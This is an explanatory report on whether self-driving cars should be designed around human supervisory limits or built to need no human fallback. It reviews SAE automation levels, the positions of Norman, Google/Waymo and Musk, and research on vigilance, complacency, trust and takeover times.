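# Should self-driving cars be designed around human nature, or so that they never need a human to take over?

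## Who takes over when the car cannot cope

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. People have been able to buy cars that do much of this since the mid-2010s, and passengers in a number of American cities now ride in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The two kinds of car can look much the same on an easy stretch of road, but the difference becomes clear when the software gets something wrong.

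Suppose a car is steering itself down a highway at 60 miles an hour with one person at the wheel. A truck has stopped in the lane ahead, but the software has not recognised it, so the car does not slow down. It also gives no warning, which makes this a silent failure. The car gets about 90 feet closer to the truck every second. Who should brake? The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over the driving when the automated system fails or reaches its limits. Much of the disagreement over how to build these cars is about whether a person can do that job.

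The car industry's answer depends on the car's level of automation, on a scale from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road continuously, ready to act at once. The driver is the fallback, so the person in the example has to see the truck unaided and brake. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car monitors the road under set conditions, such as slow traffic on an approved highway. The driver may read or watch a film but is still the fallback and must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, or driverless operation, nobody inside has to watch the road or act as the fallback. Within its set limits, the car must deal with the truck itself or bring itself to a safe stop.

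Level 3 is the awkward level because a car cannot ask for help with a truck it has not seen. It has to detect its own difficulty, alert the driver and then keep driving safely for the several seconds the driver needs. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists this problem among the reasons carmakers have become less enthusiastic about Level 3. The driver's role is no clearer. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, asked in Shift Magazine (2019), "If I am a human driver, how do I learn to be a fallback?"

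Some researchers object to sorting cars this way. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) called the US government's levels a liability for design and regulation. The cognitive scientist and designer Donald Norman had already complained, in a keynote talk to an industry symposium, that such levels come from engineers automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to people (text in *The Human Side of Automation*, 2014). The levels do make clear who has which job, which is all this report uses them for.

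Level 2 systems depend on the driver watching the road, so carmakers fit a driver monitoring system, meaning sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings if not. Simple versions check for hands on the steering wheel. Others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and some slow the car if the driver ignores the warnings. These estimates can be wrong. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page in its owner's manual, warns that the system may not alert an inattentive driver and may alert an attentive one.

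In late 2026, Level 2 is widely on sale, Level 4 carries paying passengers, and some carmakers are dropping Level 3. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, had 1.74 million paying customers in the third quarter, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series because demand was low. Mercedes-Benz has dropped its own from the new S-Class. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless taxi service in three more cities in September, bringing the total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state data examined in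 *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla runs a much smaller robotaxi service in parts of six metropolitan areas. *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (UA.News, 2026) notes that each of its robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carries a safety driver, a trained employee who supervises the car and takes over when needed.

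### Designing around human limits

The oldest of the three main positions comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Norman's version starts from a point he first made in 1990, that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. When a system works for hundreds or thousands of hours, its supervisor learns to stop checking it. If it then fails, the supervisor, who has not been paying attention, has to notice, work out what is going on and choose a response. Airline pilots face the same problem, but they train for it in simulators and are usually high enough to have several minutes to respond. A driver has had little training since the licence test and may have a second or two.

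Norman took this further with Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), where they warned that automation might free drivers' hands but require more mental effort. In his own summary of the paper, Norman (2016) called the legal rule that a driver must stand ready to take over "a very misguided requirement". He estimated that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice and understand an anomaly. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 900 feet in that time, and the truck in the example is probably closer than that.

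Norman opened his keynote by calling himself a fan of the completely automated automobile, but he worried about the years before it arrives. For that period he proposed "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car handled the exact steering and braking. The car would also signal when it was nearing its limits, using vibrations or sounds that drivers could understand without study. Because the driver would be making decisions all the time, the car would never have to call them back to the task. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, worked on another part of the remedy, minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars.

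Others on this side accept that drivers must supervise the car, and want carmakers to enforce it. After a driver died in 2016 with Tesla's Autopilot engaged, the urban planner Antonio Loro argued in Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* that such a system must be "easy to use well, and hard to use poorly". Loro said a somewhat failure-prone car might be acceptable, so long as it never fails to keep its driver engaged. Loro thought constant nagging was worthwhile even though it would make the product less attractive.

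Safety bodies came to similar views. Rob Molloy, chief highway crash investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Lowy (2016), in *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?*, that operators can lose awareness of their surroundings when they hand control to automation, and that this still surprises people in planes and trains after decades of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, decided to rank carmakers on their safeguards. According to Streetsblog's *How automakers can stop humans from over relying on automated safety tech* (2022), it hoped the rankings would help buyers see past the advertising and perhaps eventually prompt the federal regulator to set stronger requirements.

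### Removing the human fallback

Google also began with a person as the fallback, but gave that up after watching its own employees use the cars on their commutes. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to dip in and out of driving while being encouraged to relax. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not understand what is happening around the car well enough to respond correctly. Getting a car to drive itself is hard, but Google thought it was "probably just as hard to get people to pay attention" when they are bored or tired. The company therefore decided to build vehicles that drive from door to door without human intervention.

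That sentence is more tentative than the policy it supports. Google only suspected which of two problems was harder, and had seriously worked on just one of them. The company reports that it spent some time thinking about features to keep drivers engaged. Safety was not its only motive, since a car that needs no driver can also carry people who are unable to drive.

Google was nonetheless committed to full autonomy. Its 2015 prototype had no steering wheel or pedals, and the company hoped to bring the technology to market by 2020 (Fortune, 2015). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* soon afterwards quoted a project member who described full autonomy as the safest approach and the one that would reach the most people. It also reported that Google's test cars had gone from one disengagement (a return of control to the test driver)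 every 785 miles to one every 5,318 miles, a large improvement but still far from good enough for a car with no steering wheel.

### Keeping the driver until the software is good enough

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the fullest statement of the third position in 2019, in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, had just published video evidence that drivers using Autopilot mostly stayed alert enough to take over in time. But Musk said the system was improving so fast that drivers' alertness would soon not matter. If software is many times safer than a person, he argued, adding a person does little for safety and could even reduce it. He compared the human driver to an elevator operator, since nobody today would feel safer if a stranger with a lever could stop the elevator between floors.

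Musk accepted that driver monitoring makes sense for a system at or below human reliability. He saw the driver as a temporary fallback, needed until the car was shown to be safer than a person. Regulators might want it to be 200 or 300 per cent safer, measured by crashes per mile because deaths are too rare to give a reliable comparison. He expected Tesla to need to check for hands on the wheel for about another six months, and thought that by the next year at the latest, a human who intervened would be making the car less safe. Fridman disagreed about the monitoring in his introduction, saying he thought well-designed cameras would help in the long term too.

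The forecast was wrong by years. Musk also said in 2019 that the cars Tesla was then building had the hardware for full self-driving, but in April 2026 he admitted that their computer would never run the software unsupervised, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders that he would be "shocked" if unsupervised driving did not work everywhere on Earth in 2027, the same word he had used about 2020. Tesla's head of AI software has been more careful, and expects customers' cars to start driving unsupervised around the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network and inside its zones.

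For now, Tesla's instructions are strict. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual page requires "a fully attentive driver" and says that the cabin camera monitors attention. In release notes reproduced by Teslascope, Tesla tells owners that the feature does not make the car autonomous and adds, "Do not become complacent." Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking a system less often than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far, and it is not obvious that anyone can avoid it just by being told to. But Musk told the December meeting that owners were very close to being able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. Tesla has also begun to relax its monitoring, which fits Musk's 2019 view of what monitoring is for. The notes for its November 2026 software, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list a 25-fold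 improvement in the rate of critical interventions and less strict driver monitoring in the settings for faster driving.

### Three claims that evidence can test

Most of the dispute comes down to these:

1. People are unreliable supervisors of a car that nearly always drives well.
2. Design cannot correct this well enough, whether through monitoring, warnings, training or a different division of the work.
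3. Makers can build a car with no human fallback that is safe enough, soon enough, to be the better course.

| Position | People are unreliable supervisors | Design cannot correct this well enough | A car with no human fallback can be safe enough, soon enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design around human limits | Accepts | Denies | Norman accepts it as the end state but plans for a long and dangerous wait |
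| Remove the human fallback | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Keep the driver for now | Relies on drivers today, and holds that their lapses will soon stop mattering | Treats it as a passing question | Accepts, and expects to get there by improving cars that customers already drive |

If the software makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and the driver misses a share *m* of them, then *e* × *m* errors per million miles go uncaught. Loro would tolerate a moderate *e* and try to reduce *m*, while Musk tries to reduce *e*. Google stopped relying on the driver, which amounts to setting *m* at 1, so *e* has to be tiny.

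If the two numbers were independent, each software update would cut the uncaught errors in proportion. Musk's course would then get safer with every step, though whether any one step was safe enough would still depend on how many errors were left. Norman argues that the two numbers are linked, because a more reliable car gives its driver less to do and the driver's mind wanders. If Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement is real, but drivers who used to miss one error in a hundred now miss one in four because the better software has lulled them, the whole gain is gone. Those two shares are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The question for the experiments and the crash data is whether drivers' attention declines fast enough to cancel the progress in the software. Musk's elevator comparison adds one more quantity, the crashes that people cause by taking control from software that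 was driving safely.

Someone who accepts that people supervise badly, and that design cannot fix this, could still conclude that people should keep driving, with software that steps in only to prevent a crash. Google's choice also depends on the third claim, that cars can do without human supervision, which has had serious doubters. According to The Autopian's *One of the oldest professional computing technology organizations says fully automated AVs may never be able to operate safely*, a technical brief from the Association for Computing Machinery said it was unclear whether they could, except on limited roads and under controlled conditions. Jeff Kaufman's post *Why Isn't Tesla Level 3?* (jefftk, 2024) argued more narrowly that Tesla could have picked one highway, in daylight and slow traffic, and taken full legal responsibility there, as Mercedes had done. Because Tesla had not, Kaufman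 inferred that its hardware and software were not yet good enough.

Waymo now carries passengers without a driver on a large scale, and by the end of September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles unsupervised. Whether driverless cars are arriving "soon enough" depends on where a person lives and whether they hail a car or own one. Mercedes does not expect Level 4 in its private cars until after 2030, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Its customers will be supervising Level 2 systems in the meantime, so how well a person can watch a machine that rarely fails still matters a great deal, even if Google was right about where cars should end up.

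## Why people may be poor at watching a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists studied this problem in factories, ships and aircraft long before anyone could buy a car that steered itself. Computers had taken over routine control, and people stayed on to deal with whatever went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge traced the problem to designers who regard people as unreliable, automate everything they can, and leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

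### What happens to the person left watching

The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at noticing them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist Mackworth asked British radar operators to watch a rigged clock for two hours and look for errors in the sweep of its hand. Their accuracy dropped after about 30 minutes, and more recent versions of the experiment found a drop after 15. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to detect such events instead. But then a person has to notice when the alarm fails, as it does when the car's system doesn't see a truck.

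Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "humanly impossible", which is a stronger claim than a drop in accuracy can support. Operators whose accuracy has dropped still catch some errors, and a road gives a driver more to look at than a clock face does. It is safer to conclude that a driver with nothing to do will miss more in the second hour than in the first ten minutes.

Even a fully alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions one by one, because the computer was given the job for weighing more factors, and faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In a car, this means judging by the car's movements. If the software has missed a truck ahead, the driver sees only that the car has not started braking, and for a second or two a car that is going to brake late looks the same.

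Taking over is hard for different reasons than watching. Physical skills fade without practice, and Bainbridge thought fine control and timing suffered most. In the process plants she wrote about, experienced operators moved the process smoothly to a new level, while novices overshot and had to correct. An expert who has only watched for months may be as unskilled as a novice, and has to take over when the process is already going wrong. Operators also need to know what has been happening. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the road ahead, but may not know that a motorcycle has been in the blind spot for the last minute. The theory therefore predicts clumsy steering and swerves into occupied lanes as well as late braking.

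Bainbridge reported concern that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained in years of manual work, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Most people who supervise a car today learned to drive without much help from software. If the same concern applies to driving, tests on today's drivers will make supervision look easier than it will be for people who learn in cars that do the steering.

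Her advice depended on how quickly someone must respond to a failure. If there are several minutes to respond, a person can work out what is wrong and shut the process down. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her example was a nuclear reactor, but the description also fits a car closing on an unseen truck fairly well. For failures in between, she recommended frequent practice on realistic simulators. She said that operators of the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most training.

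Norman agreed about the danger but blamed it on missing feedback in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the paper behind his warning about nearly complete automation. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot silently corrected for it until it could correct no further, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman thought a first officer flying by hand would have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction. He also cited a United Airlines simulator study in which automation played no part. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise this and put things right, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

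Norman blamed the silence in all of these cases. More pessimistically, the United study could also mean that people are slow to catch a failure in any partner who is normally competent. And better feedback would help with only some of a car's failures. A car that has to steer harder and harder against a soft tyre could warn its driver, but software that has not detected a truck cannot warn anyone about it. Norman concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so, because the level in between could take control from people but could not handle every abnormality. This is an early form of the argument for skipping the middle stage.

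### How a good record turns into too much trust

Bainbridge said little about why one operator relies on a machine and another switches it off. Researchers still discuss this in terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. *Use* is choosing to turn automation on or off, *misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Misuse need not break any rule. A driver who keeps their hands on the wheel, as the manual requires, is still misusing the system if they have stopped checking it. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, likewise warn that even drivers who dutifully monitor a Level 2 car can have poor awareness and fading skills.

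According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends on their workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how clearly it displays what it is doing. All three work against a driver whose phone is ringing, whose car has behaved perfectly for weeks and whose dashboard shows only a small icon. When people ignore automation or turn it off, the cause is usually false alarms, which designers underestimate because they forget how rare the real danger is. Suppose a collision warning catches every real danger, which occurs once every 10,000 miles, but also sounds falsely every 100 miles. About 99 per cent of its warnings are false, so drivers will learn to ignore it or turn it off, which is a problem for any design that relies on warnings to keep drivers attentive.

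*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) made trust central to the subject. It treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Experience and hearsay shape a person's beliefs about a system, and those beliefs affect how much the person trusts it. Trust produces an intention to rely on the system, which leads to reliance unless something prevents it, such as a shortage of time. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it can cause harm even when a problem develops slowly. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew ever intervening.

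Lee and See also asked how precisely a person's trust matches what a system can do. When trust has poor *resolution*, a large change in the system's capability barely changes how much the person trusts it. When trust has poor *specificity*, the person trusts the system as a whole without distinguishing its functions. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane for 5,000 miles may trust it equally to stop for a parked truck, though the two abilities have little to do with each other. Merat and Louw point out that software updates make it harder to match trust to capability, because the driver must keep revising their understanding of what the car can do.

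Lee and See traced people's trust in a system to its past performance, an understanding of how it works, and its stated purpose. New users have no record to go on, so a description of what the system is for can strongly influence their trust at first. On this account, a name such as Full Self-Driving can lead buyers to trust the system too much before they have driven the car.

Simple arithmetic suggests that even careful, observant drivers often cannot learn from their own driving how much to trust the car. Assuming that failures come at random and each driver covers 12,000 miles a year, about 89 drivers in 100 will see no failure all year if the software fails once per 100,000 miles. If it fails once per million miles, about 99 in 100 will see none. Most owners of the worse car will therefore have the same failure-free year as most owners of a car ten times more reliable.

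Drivers' reliance on automation can depend on perceived risk as well as trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 people in a driving simulator and asked them at intersections to rate their trust in the automation, the risk they felt and their mental workload. In their model, each driver has a threshold for each of these, and keeps the automation on if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. Trust, perceived risk or both drove the choice for most participants. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because participants had no second task. The study measured whether people left the automation on, not whether they watched it, and the automation never failed. But MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021), a review of research on complacency, describes pilots who kept using automation the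 whole time it was failing.

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later explained complacency through attention, which people must divide among competing tasks, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). When the automated task keeps going well, people shift their attention to tasks that seem to need it more, which is sensible until the automation fails. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. For drivers, this predicts the worst lapses when something else competes for their attention, and it gives little reason to expect experienced owners to do better than new ones.

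### Four lapses that need different remedies

Researchers do not always distinguish between over-trust and complacency. Merat and Louw note that people sometimes refer to over-trust as complacency. The difference matters to anyone designing a remedy, and the example of the stopped truck illustrates it.

| Lapse | What the driver does as the car nears the truck | Remedy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
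| Distraction | Reads a message and does not see the truck | A camera that detects eyes off the road and triggers a warning at once; locking the phone or screen |
| Over-trust | Sees the truck in good time but waits, sure that the car will brake | Honest names and advertising, training, a display of what the car has detected |
| Complacency | Knows the car can miss a stopped truck, but after months without trouble looks ahead only now and then | Regular decisions for the driver to make, so that looking ahead is part of the job |
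| Vigilance decrement | Has stared at an empty highway for an hour and is slow to register the truck | Breaks, shorter spells of automation, automatic braking that does not rely on the driver |

A camera that tracks the eyes should catch a driver who is reading and may catch one who rarely looks up. It will miss a driver who watches the road but believes the car always brakes, and one who watches the road but is tired. Training could correct that belief, but even a well-trained driver would tire after an hour of empty highway. Bainbridge warned against creating artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

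The lapses should also develop over different periods. A vigilance decrement grows during a single trip, and a break should help. Complacency grows over weeks or months of good service, so it would already be present in the first minute of a trip. Over-trust could be highest on the day of purchase. Distraction may be intentional, because customers may buy the car so they can do other things. Hutchins told Scientific American that nobody would buy a partially automated car just to monitor the automation, since people already eat, put on make-up and talk on the phone at the wheel and would want to do more of it.

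### When a better car is more dangerous

All four lapses raise *m*, the share of software failures that a driver misses, while better software lowers *e*, the failure rate. The invented figures in this table show how a rise in *m* can counteract a fall in *e*. As before, *e* × *m* is the rate of failures that nobody handles.

| Car | Software fails | Driver misses | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
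| Mediocre software, alert driver | Once per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 miles |
| Good software, inattentive driver | Once per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | One per 50,000 miles |
| Excellent software, nobody watching | Once per 1,000,000 miles | All | One per 1,000,000 miles |

The good software fails a tenth as often as the mediocre software, but its driver misses 20 times as large a share of the failures, so the car is twice as dangerous. In general, moving from version 1 to version 2 makes the car safer only if

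*m*₂ / *m*₁ < *e*₁ / *e*₂

Better software leads to fewer missed failures only if the driver's miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the software's failure rate shrinks. The excellent software easily meets this condition because it fails a hundredth as often as the good software, while the miss rate can rise at most fivefold, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1. The harm from inattention is limited because a driver can't miss more than every failure. A driver who starts by missing 1 in 100 can get at most 100 times worse, so software that improves more than a hundredfold must still lead to fewer missed failures.

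Both sides can cite this table. Those who would skip the middle stage can point to the second row, where the product is more dangerous than the one it replaces because it works better and its driver pays less attention. In 2016, Scientific American reported that Ford and Volvo, like Google, seemed determined to avoid that stage. Hutchins thought the official levels of automation encouraged people to see "steps on the same path" where the paths actually diverged. Those who expect to pass through the middle stage can point to the last row. They can also argue that the inattentive driver in the second row is still worth having, because that driver catches four failures out of five. Without a driver at that stage, the car would have an unhandled failure every 10,000 miles, five times as many.

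All self-driving software has to improve through every rate between one failure per 1,000 miles and one per million, even if its developer skips the middle. The dispute is about who sits in the car meanwhile, paying customers or a company's trained safety drivers, and how many miles they cover. Over a billion miles, the mediocre, good and excellent cars would have 10,000, 20,000 and 1,000 unhandled failures respectively. If people would otherwise have kept driving the mediocre car, a billion miles in the good one adds 10,000 failures. Each billion miles in the excellent car instead of the mediocre one prevents 9,000, so the good car makes up for its extra failures only if it brings the excellent car forward by at least a little over a billion miles of driving. Whether it does depends on how much the developer learns from customers' driving that it could not have learned from its own.

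With nobody watching, as in the last row, safety depends entirely on the failure rate being as low as the maker believes. Merat and Louw quote Parasuraman and Riley's warning that automation that makes a system less vulnerable to operators' errors makes it more vulnerable to designers' errors. If the excellent software actually failed once per 40,000 miles, the car would be the most dangerous in the table. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no worse than one failure per million miles, a maker would need about three million miles without a failure, in conditions like those the car will meet in service.

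### Does the miss rate have to rise?

The bad result in the second row depends on the driver's miss rate rising from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. Bainbridge, Parasuraman and Lee all give reasons to expect a rise, but none of their theories predicts how large it will be. The break-even point here is 1 in 10, and only experiments on detection and takeover can show whether real drivers miss more or less than that.

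There is also reason to think that the rise levels off. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year sees about 12 failures in the mediocre car and about one in the good car, a difference big enough that attention could well collapse. But hardly any driver would see a difference between one failure per 100,000 miles and one per million, so it is not clear why experience alone would make anyone watch less. Beyond some point, then, better software should mean a safer car, much as Musk expects. The theory is most worrying for the stretch before that point, where failures go from familiar to rare. Apart from experience, advertising can also lower attention, and so can a maker that relaxes its monitoring as the software improves.

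A single miss rate also hides differences among the failures. Suppose the mediocre car has 100 failures in 100,000 miles. In 90 of them it does something obvious, such as drifting towards the verge, and the driver always catches it. The other ten are silent and hard to spot, and the driver misses one, which gives the 1 in 100 in the first row. Now an update removes all 90 obvious failures. The software fails a tenth as often, but the driver misses one in ten of the remaining failures, so the car has as many unhandled failures as before. The miss rate can therefore rise tenfold while the driver stays as attentive as ever, and a large fall in the failure rate may not make the car safer if the easy failures went first. The miss rate could also fall if the remaining failures are ones a person would spot at once, such as not reacting to a truck standing in the lane in daylight.

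Finally, the multiplication leaves out the harm that drivers do by stepping in. Merat and Louw describe how a person who takes back the steering unnecessarily can disturb a safe path and cause a collision. A 2026 crash in which a driver overrode the system has made this possibility less hypothetical. In the good car, a driver who catches four failures in five rescues it once every 12,500 miles, and would have to cause harm more often than that to be a net danger. In the excellent car, a driver who caught half the failures would rescue it once every two million miles. One harmful intervention per million miles would then make the car safer without the driver.

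Musk's elevator operator comparison applies to that last car, not to the one before it. Bainbridge's point about fading skills somewhat strengthens Musk's case, since people who seldom drive may intervene badly even when they are right to intervene. Merat and Louw suggest that a person should have less authority to take control after the system has been driving for a long time, and ask whether a car that is working properly should give control to an impaired driver who demands it.

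## Experiments on attention and taking back control

Researchers can test whether drivers miss more failures as software improves by giving people a machine to supervise and then making it fail. Mackworth's radar operators had only a clock to watch, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people other work as well. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), 40 volunteers used a simple flight simulator in 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some volunteers, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady automation had become much worse at noticing what it missed. People who only had to monitor the automation noticed nearly all the malfunctions it missed,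 whether it was steady or not.

In driving simulators, people soon look at other things when the car is driving itself, even at Level 2, where their only job is to supervise it. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) had 27 people drive a highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, then gave them a surprise memory test. With the automation on, they had looked at more of the roadside billboards and could recognise more of the logos. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) gave their 34 participants no side task, but still found long looks at the car's tablet screen while a Level 3 system drove. Reading the tablet was arguably part of the driver's job, since it displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and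 how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

In the closest driving equivalent of the clock test, which lasted 40 minutes, Greenlee and colleagues asked people to press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in the lane and to ignore vehicles stopped safely. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, people who drove manually did as well at the end as at the beginning, while people with partial automation gave more false alarms and got worse at telling the two kinds of vehicle apart. Over the whole drive, however, the difference between manual and automated driving was not significant. The vigilance decrement does occur in cars, but 40 minutes was too short for it to affect performance much.

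### Taking over after a warning

Researchers have studied takeovers after a warning, as in Level 3 products, far more than any other kind. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds.

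At 70 mph, a typical motorway speed, a car travels about 103 feet per second, so it covers 280 feet before the average driver responds to a warning. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 0.7 g, takes roughly another 230 feet. To stop short of a stationary truck, the average driver needs the warning when the truck is still about 510 feet away, or five seconds at that speed.

Many of the studies compared two conditions, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences between them. The last column shows each difference as distance traveled at 70 mph.

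| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s | +139 ft |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +137 ft |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s | +122 ft |
| Other traffic present (few studies) | +0.49 s | +50 ft |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s | +30 ft |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −103 ft |
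| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 s | −145 ft |

The driver's age had no consistent effect. Holding a device mattered much more than being distracted, presumably because the driver had to put it down somewhere.

The first row means that drivers who had more time took longer to take over, so these figures do not simply measure how fast people can react. In one experiment, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, with a 60-second countdown, participants took 19.8 seconds, probably because there was no hurry. The effect of practice is a bigger problem when applying the average to real cars. In many experiments the same person takes over several times, but an owner who has not had to take over all year is much like a participant doing it for the first time.

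Drivers who respond quickly don't necessarily drive well afterwards. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, slides about the same 129 studies, pointed out that the analysis covered how long drivers took, not how well they then drove. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, tried to connect the two in a review of 100 articles. They define a takeover as ending when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. People get their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in easy and difficult situations, perhaps because this is largely a reflex, but working out what to do takes longer when there is more to consider. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that the review cites, young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds in light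 traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. After the first two degrees of steering, the driver may still have to check the next lane, finish the swerve and steady the car.

To estimate how much extra time this takes, Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers had recommended with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, the recommendations allowed six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A sensible warning would therefore last nearly nine seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels almost 900 feet. This is close to Norman's estimate of ten seconds, though his was for drivers who get no warning. Many experiments have used a seven-second warning, and at least two research groups have questioned whether that is enough.

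Even nine seconds will be too short for some people. Some drivers take much longer than most to take over, and Martens and Zhang noted that collisions come from these slow drivers. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a lopsided shape common in response times, about one in 12 needed more than seven seconds and one in 80 more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of the slow drivers may have been taking their time.

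Warning everyone much earlier has its own problems. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse again when the warning time is longer than necessary, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe this only qualitatively, though, and older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. More basically, a car can give a 30-second warning at 70 mph only if it can recognise trouble more than half a mile away.

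It's unclear how far these figures apply outside the laboratory, because only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, less than half the studies' average of 2.72 seconds. But the people in those cars were presumably test drivers who were paid to expect trouble, so the difference doesn't prove that simulators make people slower.

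### Hitting an obstacle in plain sight

Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from drivers who received a warning. The driver in this report's opening example gets no warning about the truck. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied that kind of failure in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using a test track near Gothenburg. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that followed another car around the track at up to 43 mph. The SUV steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds, or 200 feet, ahead of the driver.

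The Volvo braked by itself for the first 30 drivers. It did not brake or give a warning for the other 76, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers had told all 76 drivers to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. About a week earlier, 60 of them had attended a training session on the car's limitations, which covered objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a dashboard message to look ahead, and 30 of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but some drivers still crashed.

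Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Having to hold the wheel made no difference to how people responded, but trust in the car did. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to deal with the object crashed, and 95 per cent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

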